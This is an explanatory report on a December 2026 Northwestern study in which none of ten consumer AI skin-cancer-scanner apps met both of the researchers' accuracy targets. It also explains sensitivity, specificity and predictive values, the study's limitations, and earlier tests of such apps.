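# Consumer AI Skin-Scanner Apps and Missed Skin Cancers: The December 2026 Northwestern Study and the Evidence Around It

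## Skin cancer, mole-checking apps and how a test is scored

Skin-scanner apps are consumer phone apps that use artificial intelligence to assess a mole or other spot on the skin from a photograph, giving results such as "low risk" or "high risk". According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), doctors worry that the apps may miss cancers or raise needless alarms, and a Northwestern Medicine team reported in December 2026 that none of ten such apps met the team's accuracy targets for both kinds of error.

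### The cancers and how deadly they are

A lesion is any abnormal spot or growth on the skin, harmless or not, and a mole is one kind. Nearly all skin cancers are one of three types.

Basal cell carcinoma accounts for about 8 in 10 skin cancers, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Basal Cell Carcinomas*. It grows slowly, rarely spreads and very rarely kills, though untreated tumors can grow into nearby bone. Squamous cell carcinoma makes up most of the rest and is more dangerous. It kills roughly 4,000 to 9,000 people a year in the US, according to the society's *Key Statistics for Squamous Cell Carcinoma of the Skin*. Both cancers start in keratinocytes, the cells that form most of the skin's outer layer.

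Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that give skin its color. It is much rarer than the most common skin cancers but more likely to spread. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* projects 112,000 new invasive melanomas and 8,510 melanoma deaths in the US in 2026. It also projects 122,680 cases of melanoma in situ, which has not yet grown beyond the layer of cells where it began.

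The figures for the two common cancers are much less certain than those for melanoma. US cancer registries do not normally record these cases because there are so many, according to *Skin Cancer Statistics* from the CDC, the federal public health agency. One widely used estimate, 5.4 million cases a year in 3.3 million people, is based on 2012 data. The CDC estimates from a survey of medical spending that 6.1 million adults are treated each year. Melanoma is often said to cause most skin cancer deaths, and it probably does, but this is also uncertain. Based on the American Cancer Society's range for squamous cell carcinoma deaths, melanoma could kill anywhere from slightly fewer people than squamous cell carcinoma to twice as many.

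The main precancer is actinic keratosis, a common result of long sun exposure that can progress to invasive squamous cell carcinoma. Cancers and precancers together are the "concerning" lesions that an app should flag, and only a biopsy can confirm them. A lesion is benign if a biopsy or follow-up shows it to be harmless.

Melanoma gets most of the attention because survival depends so much on catching it early. Five-year relative survival compares patients with similar people who do not have the cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* lists it as 100% for melanoma still confined to its original site at diagnosis, 76% if it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% if it has reached distant parts of the body. A surgeon can usually cure an early melanoma by cutting it out with a margin of normal skin. Thicker tumors are more likely to have spread. New drugs have improved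 survival in advanced disease, where it was 15% in the mid-2000s, but most of those patients still die within five years.

The 100% survival figure somewhat overstates the benefit of early detection. In National Cancer Institute data, the rate of new melanomas more than tripled, from 8.8 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 28.3 in 2023. The death rate rose far less, from 2.1 per 100,000 in 1975 to a peak of 2.8 in 2009, then fell to 2.0 by 2023. Better treatment explains some of that gap. Another part is probably that doctors now find many melanomas that would never have killed anyone, and those cases raise the survival rate for early disease.

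### From a suspicious spot to a diagnosis

The usual path starts when a patient or a doctor notices something odd. For melanoma, the standard memory aid is the ABCDE rule:

- **A**symmetry: one half of the mole does not match the other.
- **B**order: the edges are ragged, notched or blurred.
- **C**olor: the pigment is uneven.
- **D**iameter: the mole is more than 6 millimeters across, about the size of a pencil eraser.
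- **E**volution: the mole has changed over time.

Some melanomas lack these signs, and the rule does not fit the other cancers well. A basal cell carcinoma may be a small, shiny pink bump that bleeds easily, and a squamous cell carcinoma may be a rough lump or a flat reddish patch.

A doctor then looks at the lesion, first with the naked eye and often through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that cuts the glare from the skin's surface. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), this reveals colors and structures inside the upper skin that the unaided eye cannot see, such as the fine network of pigment in a mole. Dermoscopy improves detection moderately. In clinical studies covered in *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, doctors caught 82.6% of melanomas with dermoscopy and 70.5% with the naked eye alone. An ordinary phone camera has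 no such lens, so most app users submit something closer to the naked-eye view.

If the doctor still cannot rule out cancer, the next step is a biopsy, in which the doctor removes all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Researchers use the pathologist's diagnosis as the reference standard, which means they score other tests, including apps, by comparing their results with it.

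A pathologist's diagnosis is a good but imperfect standard. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to read slides from 792 lesions that had looked suspicious enough for German hospital doctors to biopsy. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Melanoma in situ was the hardest category, with full agreement on only 10 of 73 cases. The panel also overruled the hospital's own pathologist on 14.9% of the lesions. Pathologists would disagree less about plainly harmless moles, but doctors don't usually biopsy those. So when a study scores an app against a single pathologist's reading, some of the scores will be wrong, especially for early melanoma, where a correct answer matters a great deal.

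In the same study, 373 of the 792 lesions turned out to be harmless moles, which gives a sense of how many false alarms doctors accept in ordinary practice.

### From photograph to verdict

The first generation of apps was designed to follow the ABCDE checklist. Those covered in the 2012 review *e-Health Tools for Targeting and Improving Melanoma Screening* measured features close to those signs in the user's picture, and the user typically entered the lesion's size and whether it had changed.

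Most current skin AI instead uses an image classifier, usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers run it on pictures with known diagnoses and compare its output with the correct labels. A training procedure adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through thousands of pictures, the network's output matches the labels fairly well, even though nobody has written rules about features such as ragged borders.

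The training pictures therefore matter a lot. *MDSkin-Net* (Li, Bedros and colleagues, 2026) describes a research classifier, not a consumer app, built from a public collection of 2,750 images, 2,000 of them used for training. The collection holds 1,843 moles, 521 melanomas and 386 seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths that can resemble cancer. Nearly one picture in five is a melanoma, a far higher share than people would find by photographing their own moles. All of the images are dermoscopic. Phone snapshots are a different kind of image, so a developer who trains a classifier on pictures like these and releases it for phone use has to test whether it still works.

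*An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* describes SkinVision, a Dutch app that first checks that the photograph is sharp, that the lesion stands out from the surrounding skin and that it is near the center. A neural network then sorts the picture into low or high risk, and the user sees the result directly. In that study, trained dermatologists also reviewed every picture and could send the user a correction within 48 hours, so users did not have to rely on the network alone.

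A classifier of this kind normally produces a score, say from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for pictures that look more like the cancers in its training set. The developer picks a cut-off, and the app labels scores at or above it "high risk" and scores below it "low risk". The user does not see this step. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of cancer unless the developer has checked, on people like the app's users, that about 70% of lesions with that score are cancers.

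### Sensitivity, specificity and the cut-off

To score an app, researchers run it on lesions with a known diagnosis and sort the results into four groups. True positives (TP) are concerning lesions that the app flags, and false negatives (FN) are concerning lesions that it clears. False positives (FP) are benign lesions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign lesions that it clears. Four measures follow:

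- **Sensitivity** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of concerning lesions that the app flags.
- **Specificity** = TN / (TN + FP), the share of benign lesions that it correctly clears.
- **Positive predictive value** = TP / (TP + FP), the chance that an alarming verdict is right.
- **Negative predictive value** = TN / (TN + FN), the chance that a reassuring verdict is right.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the app is right about lesions with a given diagnosis. A user has only the app's verdict, and the predictive values measure how often that verdict is right.

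In this invented example, an app scores pictures of 100 lesions, 20 concerning and 80 benign. It scores each picture once, and the rows below differ only in where the developer puts the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Concerning lesions flagged (of 20) | Benign lesions flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flags everything) | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 20% | none to count |
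| 0.2 | 19 | 40 | 95% | 50% | 32% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 95% | 71% | 88% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more concerning lesions but causes 24 more false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes most of the false alarms, but the app then misses half of the concerning lesions. The classifier is the same in every row. To improve both measures at once, the developer would need one that separates the two groups of pictures better.

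The top row shows why a sensitivity figure quoted alone can mislead. An app that flags every lesion has a sensitivity of 100%, even if it never analyzes a photograph. The user learns nothing from it, because one lesion in five is concerning before the scan and one flagged lesion in five is concerning after it. An app that clears every lesion would be just as useless, yet it would have a specificity of 100% and classify 80 of the 100 lesions correctly.

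Real classifiers show the same trade. The developers of a model for ordinary clinical photographs, described in *Melanoma Clinical Decision Support System* (2023), reported it at three cut-offs:

- 96.8% sensitivity with 75.4% specificity
- 91.7% for both
- 86.6% sensitivity with 93.4% specificity

They chose these cut-offs after seeing the model's results, which tends to make the numbers look better than they will on new patients. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) were stricter and fixed the cut-off beforehand, aiming for 95% sensitivity. They got a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%, so the algorithm flagged about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma. At the default cut-off of 0.5, Li and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 52.1% and a specificity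 of 94.8%. The two groups used different images, so we can't tell from these numbers which algorithm is better, but they do show how much the choice of cut-off can affect sensitivity and specificity.

Choosing the cut-off is a matter of judgment because the two errors do different kinds of harm. A false alarm can mean a week of worry, a doctor's visit and perhaps a small scar, while a missed melanoma can be fatal, particularly if someone puts off seeing a doctor because of a reassuring result. This is a reason to aim for high sensitivity, up to the point where false alarms are so common that users ignore them or clinics cannot keep up.

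### Why the same app can be right more or less often

Sensitivity and specificity stay roughly the same when cancer is rarer or more common among the lesions tested, as long as the lesions themselves are of similar difficulty. Predictive values do not. Monaghan and colleagues, in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general rule: the rarer the disease, the less an alarming result can be trusted and the more a reassuring one can. With p for the share of lesions that are concerning,

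Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In the invented table, p was 20%, which might suit a clinic where doctors have already picked out the suspicious lesions. Suppose instead that people at home scan 1,000 spots and only 10 are concerning, so p is 1%. With the cut-off at 0.5, the app flags 8 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 benign spots. Only 8 of the 206 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 4%.

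The negative predictive value rises to 99.7% because 99% of the spots were harmless to begin with, but the app still cleared two of the ten that were not.

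## How the December 2026 study tested ten apps and what it found

*Annals of Internal Medicine* published "Clinical Performance of Mobile Applications for Detecting Skin Cancer" on December 1, 2026. *Ни одно из 10 приложений для проверки родинок не распознало рак кожи* (Хусаинов, 2026), an article on the Russian site Medical Insider, lists Zhang, Ahmed and Marzouk as the first three authors and Murad Alam, a Northwestern dermatologist, as the senior author. The National Cancer Institute funded the work. The study was cross-sectional: it compared the apps' results with diagnoses at one point in time and did not follow patients afterwards.

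### The apps and the photographs

The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms related to skin cancer. Some of the apps had names like "AI dermatologist" and "AI skin scanner" and promised an assessment within seconds, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test as Study Finds One Missed* (2026). Sixteen apps qualified, but six had disappeared from the stores by April 2026, so the team tested the other ten. Хусаинов calls these ten popular, but a keyword search can also find apps that hardly anyone uses.

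The researchers did not name the apps, International Business Times reports. People who use a skin-scanner app therefore can't look up how it performed, and other scientists can't repeat the test on the same ten.

Trained clinic staff took the photographs, which came from 193 patients at Northwestern Medicine and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. There were 110 benign lesions and 83 concerning ones, including 20 melanomas, which adds up to one lesion per patient. The study compared the apps' results with biopsy results, for which specialists had examined tissue from every lesion, including the benign ones. ABC News says the apps' results were compared with "doctors' assessments", which could suggest a dermatologist's opinion of the same pictures.

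*Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a short report on the Russian science site N + 1, gives the most exact figures in the news coverage. It mentions that the team used two photographs from each patient, but not how they scored a lesion when an app flagged one picture and cleared the other. The scoring rule could affect the results quite a bit. Counting a lesion as flagged when either photograph raises an alarm increases sensitivity and lowers specificity, while requiring both to raise an alarm does the reverse. The team could also have scored each photograph separately.

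Readers can't tell from the published percentages which rule the team used. An app would get the lowest sensitivity, 42.2%, by flagging either 35 of 83 lesions or 70 of 166 photographs. The counts below assume one verdict per lesion.

### Scores against the two targets

The team decided in advance that an app needed a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80% to count as accurate enough. That meant flagging at least 75 of the 83 concerning lesions and clearing at least 88 of the 110 benign ones.

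| | Lowest score among the ten apps | Highest score | Target | Apps that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning lesions flagged (of 83) | 35 (42.2%) | 80 (96.4%) | 75 (90%) | 2 |
| Benign lesions cleared (of 110) | 0 (0%) | 88 (80%) | 88 (80%) | 1 |
| Melanomas flagged (of 20) | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) | none | – |

No app met both targets. The weakest app on sensitivity missed 48 concerning lesions and the strongest missed three.

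The two apps that met the sensitivity target did so only by labeling nearly every photograph as concerning, according to International Business Times. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study, gave ABC News the example of an app that checks ten spots and calls all of them skin cancer.

The app with a specificity of 0% flagged all 110 benign lesions. No app in the study flagged more than 80 of the 83 concerning lesions, so this one must have failed to flag at least three. If it rated every lesion, all the lesions it cleared were cancerous or precancerous. Labeling every lesion "high risk" would have given the same specificity and a higher sensitivity.

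Only one app met the specificity target. Гоменюк writes that its specificity exceeded 80%, but the same report gives 80% as the top of the range. Since 80% of the 110 benign lesions is exactly 88, the app probably met the target exactly and would have missed it with one more false alarm. It fell short of the sensitivity target, so it missed at least nine concerning lesions.

### The melanomas

One app detected none of the 20 melanomas, and at least one detected all 20. International Business Times reports that Alam considers false reassurance about a melanoma the biggest risk.

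The meaning of that zero depends on how the team scored melanoma detection. The team may have counted any alarm, such as a "high risk" rating or a label for another cancer, or it may have required the app to identify the lesion as melanoma. Under the stricter rule, an app could score zero even if its results directed all 20 patients to a doctor. News reports that the app "missed" or "failed to catch" the melanomas suggest that any alarm would have counted, but they don't confirm it.

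If the team did count any alarm, the app that missed all 20 melanomas must have flagged at least 35 of the other 63 concerning lesions, or 56%, because every app flagged at least 35 of the 83. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain this, since an app that flagged 35 of the 83 lesions at random would have about a one in 500,000 chance of missing all 20 melanomas. So either this app was much worse at detecting melanoma than the other concerning lesions, or the score measured something narrower than an alarm.

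On the same assumption, this app can't be one of the two that met the sensitivity target, because it missed 20 lesions and so caught at most 63 of 83, a sensitivity of 76%. It could be the app that met the specificity target. Хусаинов reports that the app that was good at recognizing harmless moles missed cancers, and separately that one app missed every melanoma, but doesn't say that they are the same app.

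Two apps detected all 20 melanomas, but neither had a specificity above 15%. They are probably the two that flagged nearly everything, though the reported figures don't prove it. If specificity again means the share of the 110 benign lesions cleared, each app cleared at most 16 and raised at least 94 false alarms. Like every app in the study, each flagged at most 80 concerning lesions, so at most 46% of its alarms were correct (80 of 174). Since 43% of all the lesions were concerning, an alarm added almost no information.

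### Did the apps "often" miss cancers?

News coverage typically emphasized missed cancers, as in Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026). ABC News wrote that the apps "can often miss dangerous spots" and can also wrongly flag harmless ones.

The news reports give the range of scores but not all ten, so the overall miss rate can only be placed between 14% and 48%. The ten apps each judged 83 concerning lesions, for a total of 830 results. The weakest app missed 48, the two that met the sensitivity target missed at least three each, and the other seven missed at least nine each, which makes the minimum 117 misses. The maximum is 395, which assumes that the best app missed three, the second-best missed eight, and the other eight missed 48 each.

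Together, the apps missed between one in seven and almost half of the concerning lesions. Even the low end counts as "often" for a product people use to check for cancer. The description doesn't fit two of the ten apps, which missed few concerning lesions but flagged too many harmless ones.

"Skin cancer" is slightly imprecise because the 83 lesions included precancers, and missing an actinic keratosis is not the same as missing a cancer. The French version, Euronews' *Les applis d’IA pour détecter le cancer de la peau manquent souvent* (2026), instead says that the apps often miss "lesions". Melanoma is the only cancer with its own figures in the coverage. One app missed all 20 melanomas, two missed none, and the other seven missed between one and 19 each, so the ten apps together missed between 27 and 153 out of a possible 200.

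The English headline's larger omission is the false alarms. One app wrongly flagged all 110 benign lesions, the best app flagged 22, and the other eight flagged at least 23 each. That is at least 316 false alarms out of 1,100 results, or 29%, and the true figure is probably much higher because several apps flagged so many lesions. The Russian version, Euronews' *Приложения с ИИ для диагностики рака кожи часто ошибаются, показало исследование* (2026), says the apps are often wrong. This is vaguer, but it covers both kinds of error and fits the results better.

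Other outlets judged the apps by different standards. The headline of *Opasne aplikacije za otkrivanje raka kože* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, calls the apps dangerous and says that none correctly identified all the lesions. That is true, but the standard is much harsher than the researchers' own. Doctors would fail it too, since they missed about one melanoma in six in the clinical studies of dermoscopy described earlier. *KI-basierte Apps zur Hautkrebserkennung noch zu unzuverlässig* (2026), in the German medical weekly Deutsches Ärzteblatt, calls the apps "still too unreliable" and gives both targets, so its readers can see what the apps failed to do.

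## What the study can and cannot show

The study tested ten apps on photographs of lesions that doctors at two large hospitals had already decided to biopsy. People using such apps at home take the pictures without help, usually of spots no doctor has seen. Some of these differences made the test easier than home use, and others made it harder.

### Clinic photographs and home photographs

According to International Business Times, the researchers acknowledged that the clinic staff probably took their pictures in better conditions than people have at home and that real-world results could be worse. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in most of the nine earlier app studies it reviewed. Even under controlled conditions, researchers struggled to get clear pictures of large lesions, ulcerated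 tumors, lesions in skin folds and spots close together.

*From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 article on melanoma screening, estimates that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% in tests on existing images often barely reach 80% or fall short of it when ordinary people use them. It attributes the drop to poor lighting, differences between phone cameras, cluttered backgrounds and lesions without pigment. The drop would probably be smaller for the Northwestern scores, because most of the tests behind the high claims used dermoscopic images, while the Northwestern team used clinical photographs, which are normally ordinary close-ups taken without a special lens.

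Poor pictures can affect apps differently. One app might flag a blurred mole as irregular, another might clear it, and a third might give no verdict. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the share of images without a verdict ranged from 1.6% to 45.2%, and most studies left those images out, which tends to make an app look better than it is. News coverage of the Northwestern study doesn't mention such images. Leaving them out would have made the apps look better, while counting them as misses would have lowered the apps' sensitivity.

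The team uploaded stored photographs, which may have put some apps at a disadvantage because uploading can bypass an app's camera guidance. An app may run checks like SkinVision's, for sharpness and centering, only when the user takes the photograph inside it. Good staff photographs would make up for much of this, but not if an app is designed for a particular distance or framing. This method also can't test apps that accept only live pictures.

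Some apps also ask questions about the lesion, and the answers can make their assessments much more accurate. In one study covered by Freeman and colleagues, a revised version of SkinVision had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 56% from photographs alone. Adding patients' answers about features and symptoms raised those figures to 80% and 78%. If any of the ten apps ask such questions and the Northwestern team skipped them, the test underestimated those apps' accuracy.

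### Lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy

Doctors rarely biopsy plainly harmless moles, so most of the 110 benign lesions had probably looked suspicious to someone, though some may have been removed because they itched or the patient disliked them. Suspicious-looking lesions would be harder for the apps to identify as benign than the ordinary moles people have at home, so the study probably understates the apps' specificity on those moles.

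The effect could be large. Suppose an app clears 50% of suspicious-looking benign lesions and 90% of ordinary moles. Its specificity would be 50% in a study of biopsied lesions, but 88% among users whose harmless spots are 95% ordinary moles.

This selection also prevents a fair comparison with doctors. If a decision to biopsy counts as an alarm, the doctors who ordered these biopsies flagged all 83 concerning lesions and all 110 benign ones. That gives them a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, the same specificity as the worst app. Neither number measures the doctors' skill, because the study included only lesions they chose to biopsy.

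The study probably overstates the apps' sensitivity across all skin cancers, because its sample has no cancers that doctors examined and wrongly dismissed, and those may also be hard for an app to recognize. It also can't show whether any app would catch a cancer that a doctor had missed, which would be one of the better reasons to use an app.

Freeman and colleagues are more pessimistic, expecting accuracy to be worse among the general public because people have a much wider range of skin conditions than the studies included. Some evidence supports this. The original SkinVision app rated 73% of melanomas as high risk in a study limited to pigmented lesions. In a study that included unpigmented lesions, it rated only 26% of cancers and precancers as high risk, and its specificity was 75% rather than 83%. An app built for moles may do badly on warts, scars or psoriasis. If people scan many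 things other than moles, the benefit of having easier moles to judge could disappear.

The Northwestern study provides stronger evidence about missed cancers than about false alarms. Some apps missed many of the cancers even though they had good photographs of them and doctors had found them suspicious. It is harder to estimate how many false alarms a home user would get, because even the app that flagged every benign lesion in the study might not flag an ordinary freckle.

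### Patients and apps missing from the sample

Patients with darker skin were underrepresented in the study, according to International Business Times. An app could therefore do badly on their lesions without its overall score changing much. If the apps do work less well on darker skin, the study's figures are too favorable for those users.

Earlier research on consumer apps does little to fill this gap. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of reviews, includes two reviews of self-screening apps and lists skin tone as "not discussed" for both. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) designed a test around skin tone, using 102 images, half of them showing malignant lesions, from a Stanford collection with a range of skin tones.

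The Northwestern study's sample of ten apps covers only part of the field. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports a 2026 count of 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer among the apps available in Europe, though the Northwestern search had different rules and may have covered a different market.

The ten apps may also have changed since the test. Гоменюк describes them as available as of April 2026, more than seven months before the paper came out. In that time, a developer could have retrained the classifier or changed its cut-off. Updates could have made the apps better or worse, and we can't predict which. This was already a problem in 2020, when Freeman and colleagues noted that the studies they reviewed didn't specify which version of the algorithm they had tested.

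Because the researchers withheld the apps' names, nobody else can check whether newer versions have improved. Two of the nine studies in Freeman and colleagues' review also left apps unnamed, four in total. When the reviewers asked for the name of one, the researchers who had tested it said they could not disclose it.

The Northwestern study did not name the ten apps it tested. Withholding names could keep people from treating the top scorer as a recommended product, but this kind of research does not require it. Shah and Agarwal named all four of the products they tested, including ChatGPT. The practical advice is the same for all ten Northwestern apps because none met both targets. The results do not show how other apps would perform.

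### What 20 melanomas can show

Another set of 20 melanomas would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows how much difference chance could make. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The news coverage doesn't include the paper's intervals, so the ones below come from the standard exact formula, assuming one verdict per lesion.

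| Result in the study | Score | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest melanoma score, 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| Highest melanoma score, 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Lowest sensitivity, 35 of 83 | 42% | 31% to 54% |
| Highest sensitivity, 80 of 83 | 96% | 90% to 99% |
| Highest specificity, 88 of 110 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Twenty melanomas are enough to show that an app misses most melanomas, but too few to show that it detects nearly all of them. The app that detected none is very unlikely to detect more than about one in six similar melanomas. The apps that detected all 20 could still be missing one in six. Establishing a sensitivity of 90% would take at least 36 melanomas with no misses, and establishing 95% would take 72.

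The zero is still much stronger evidence than the zero in Freeman and colleagues' review, which came from a study of only five melanomas. An app called SkinScan rated none of them as high risk, but the confidence interval for its true sensitivity ran from 0% to 52%, so it could have been able to catch half of all melanomas.

Chance also affects which apps pass. In a sample of this size, an app with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% and a true specificity of exactly 80% would have a slightly better than even chance of meeting each target, but only about a 30% chance of meeting both. A narrow failure would therefore mean little. The two apps that met the sensitivity target missed the specificity target by a wide margin because they flagged nearly everything. The coverage doesn't show how close the other eight came.

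The gap between the best and worst apps, 54 percentage points, is much too wide to be due to chance. If all ten had a true sensitivity of 70%, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 15 points.

A second photograph of each patient adds less information than a photograph of a new patient would, because two pictures of the same mole are similar and an app that misses the first will often miss the second. Confidence intervals that treated the 166 photographs of concerning lesions as 166 separate lesions would be too narrow.

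These intervals account only for chance in which lesions were sampled, not for the effects of better photographs, missing camera guidance or how doctors selected the lesions.

### Were the targets fair?

International Business Times reports the two targets but not why the researchers chose them. Other studies give some idea of how demanding the targets were. *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*, a 2026 review, combined results for AI tools and presented them alongside figures for clinicians from an analysis by Krakowski and colleagues. The review of reviews gives another combined result, for AI that judged ordinary photographs of suspicious pigmented lesions.

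| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern targets | 90% | 80% |
| AI tools (*How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*) | 89% | 82% |
| AI tools on ordinary photographs (*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*) | 90% | 85% |
| Clinicians without AI (Krakowski and colleagues) | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| Clinicians with AI (Krakowski and colleagues) | 81.1% | 86.1% |

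The targets are close to what AI tools achieve on average in research, so they were achievable in principle. The sensitivity target is well above the clinicians' average, which seems reasonable for a product that people may use alone, since a doctor who is unsure can feel the lesion, ask about its history or take a biopsy. The 80% specificity target was harder to meet than it looks because the benign lesions were probably unusually difficult to recognize as benign.

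It makes sense that the sensitivity target was the higher one. University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a UK study in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and general practitioners (GPs) chose between imaginary AI tools with different features. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, especially the GPs. Participants also preferred tools that health professionals use in a GP's surgery to ones that patients use alone at home, so their answers don't show that they would endorse a home app that meets the targets.

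The targets were lenient in one respect. An app could miss eight of the 83 concerning lesions and still meet the sensitivity target, even if all eight were melanomas and it detected only 12 of the 20 melanomas. A separate melanoma target would have prevented this, but with only 20 cases, an app could easily have passed or failed it by luck.

Whether 90% and 80% would be good enough at home is a different question. The two hypothetical apps below are applied to the earlier example, in which people at home scan 1,000 lesions, 10 of them concerning.

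| Hypothetical app | Concerning lesions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Alarms that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at both targets | 9 | 198 | 4% (9 of 207) | 80% |
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | no alarms | 99% |

The second app finds no cancers, yet its developer could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. The first app is far more useful, but its specificity would have to be about 99% for half of its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity. That is far higher than any specificity in the previous table.

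Freeman and colleagues did a similar calculation for 1,000 adults, 30 of them with melanoma. They used some of SkinVision's better results, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, and estimated that the app would miss four melanomas and give more than 200 people a false alarm. About 11% of the people it flagged would have melanoma. This is higher than the 4% in the previous calculation mainly because they assumed cancer was three times as common.

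The false alarms also add up for each user. Someone who scans ten harmless moles with an app that has 80% specificity will get two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 89%.

The value of the first app depends on what its users would have done without it. If they would have shown all 1,000 lesions to a doctor, the app could spare them 793 checks but miss one cancer or precancer. If they would have ignored every spot, it could lead to nine useful diagnoses and 198 unnecessary checks. Both estimates assume that people follow the app's advice. The Northwestern study tested the apps on photographs, so it can't show which situation is closer to real life.

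### Criticism and developers' responses

The initial coverage includes little debate about the study. ABC News quotes Angela Lamb, the outside dermatologist, who agrees with the study's warning and says people shouldn't use the apps to diagnose themselves or to "triage what's good or not". Neither ABC News nor International Business Times includes a response from an app developer. The apps' names were withheld, which may partly explain this, since no company has to defend a particular score. A developer who thinks the team used its app incorrectly also can't easily make that case. The main published criticism is the researchers' own list of limitations. They also said their results don't make all AI skin cancer tools useless.

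Developers did respond to a similar test by Wolf and colleagues in 2013. Lasarow, a spokesman for one app, said in Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer* that the app brought a dermatologist's method of assessment into people's homes. He said it looked for common signs of melanoma but did not make a diagnosis.

Developers can still argue that their apps don't give a diagnosis, but a person who cancels a doctor's appointment after a "low risk" result has relied on the app for a medical decision. Freeman and colleagues found that all the apps they examined carried disclaimers saying the results were only a guide and could not replace medical advice. They saw these disclaimers as an attempt to avoid responsibility for harm to users.

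## Earlier tests of apps on stored photographs, 2013 to 2022

Earlier studies had already shown much of what the Northwestern team found in 2026. In 2013, Wolf and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported that one of the four services they tested missed nearly every melanoma, while others flagged most of the harmless lesions as suspicious. The 2026 study added to this by testing apps on sale that year against accuracy targets set in advance, and by including other skin cancers as well as melanoma.

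### Four services in 2013

Wolf and colleagues used 188 photographs from their own clinic's database. Doctors had photographed each lesion before removing it, so a pathologist's diagnosis was available for all of them. The photographs showed 60 melanomas, 16 of them in situ, and 128 benign lesions, mostly ordinary moles. The researchers uploaded the pictures to four apps, which they did not name. Three used automated analysis, and the fourth, App 4, sent each picture to a dermatologist.

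*Smartphone applications for triaging adults with skin lesions* (Chuchu, Takwoingi and colleagues, 2018), a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, gives the results for each service. The counts below are calculated from the rates in that review and exclude pictures that got no verdict.

| Service and what counted as an alarm | Melanomas flagged | Benign lesions flagged |
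|---|---|---|
| App 1, "problematic" | 42 of 60 (70%) | 74 of 122 (61%) |
| App 2, "melanoma" | 40 of 58 (69%) | 80 of 127 (63%) |
| App 3, "high risk" | 4 of 59 (7%) | 7 of 111 (6%) |
| App 3, "high risk" or "medium risk" | 32 of 59 (54%) | 43 of 111 (39%) |
| App 4, "atypical" (dermatologist) | 53 of 54 (98%) | 73 of 105 (70%) |

Each of the three automated apps missed at least 30% of the melanomas, and news reports focused on those misses. But the apps also flagged benign lesions almost as often as melanomas, so their ratings provided very little information. According to HealthDay's *Accuracy of Smartphone Apps for Melanoma Risk Is Variable*, between 33% and 42% of each service's alarms were correct, in a set of pictures where 32% of the lesions were melanomas. Lower-risk ratings were no more informative. Of the 159 lesions that App 3 did not rate as high risk, 55 (35%) were melanomas,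 the same share as among all the lesions it assessed.

App 3 looks better if "medium risk" counts as an alarm, which shows how much a score can depend on how researchers interpret a vague result. Even with medium risk counted, the app missed 27 of 59 melanomas.

The dermatologist caught melanoma much more reliably than the automated apps, missing one, but called 70% of the benign lesions atypical, more than any of the apps did. As in the Northwestern study, that share would probably be lower for ordinary moles. Harmon reported in *Skin-Cancer Spotting Apps Miss Their Marks* that the dermatologist service cost $5 per assessment and took 24 hours.

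For 29 other pictures, six of them melanomas, the dermatologist either asked for another photograph or couldn't categorize the lesion. A user who gets either response hasn't been told that the lesion is harmless. Chuchu and colleagues thought such services could help people with suspicious lesions see a doctor sooner, but warned of a possible large increase in work for clinics.

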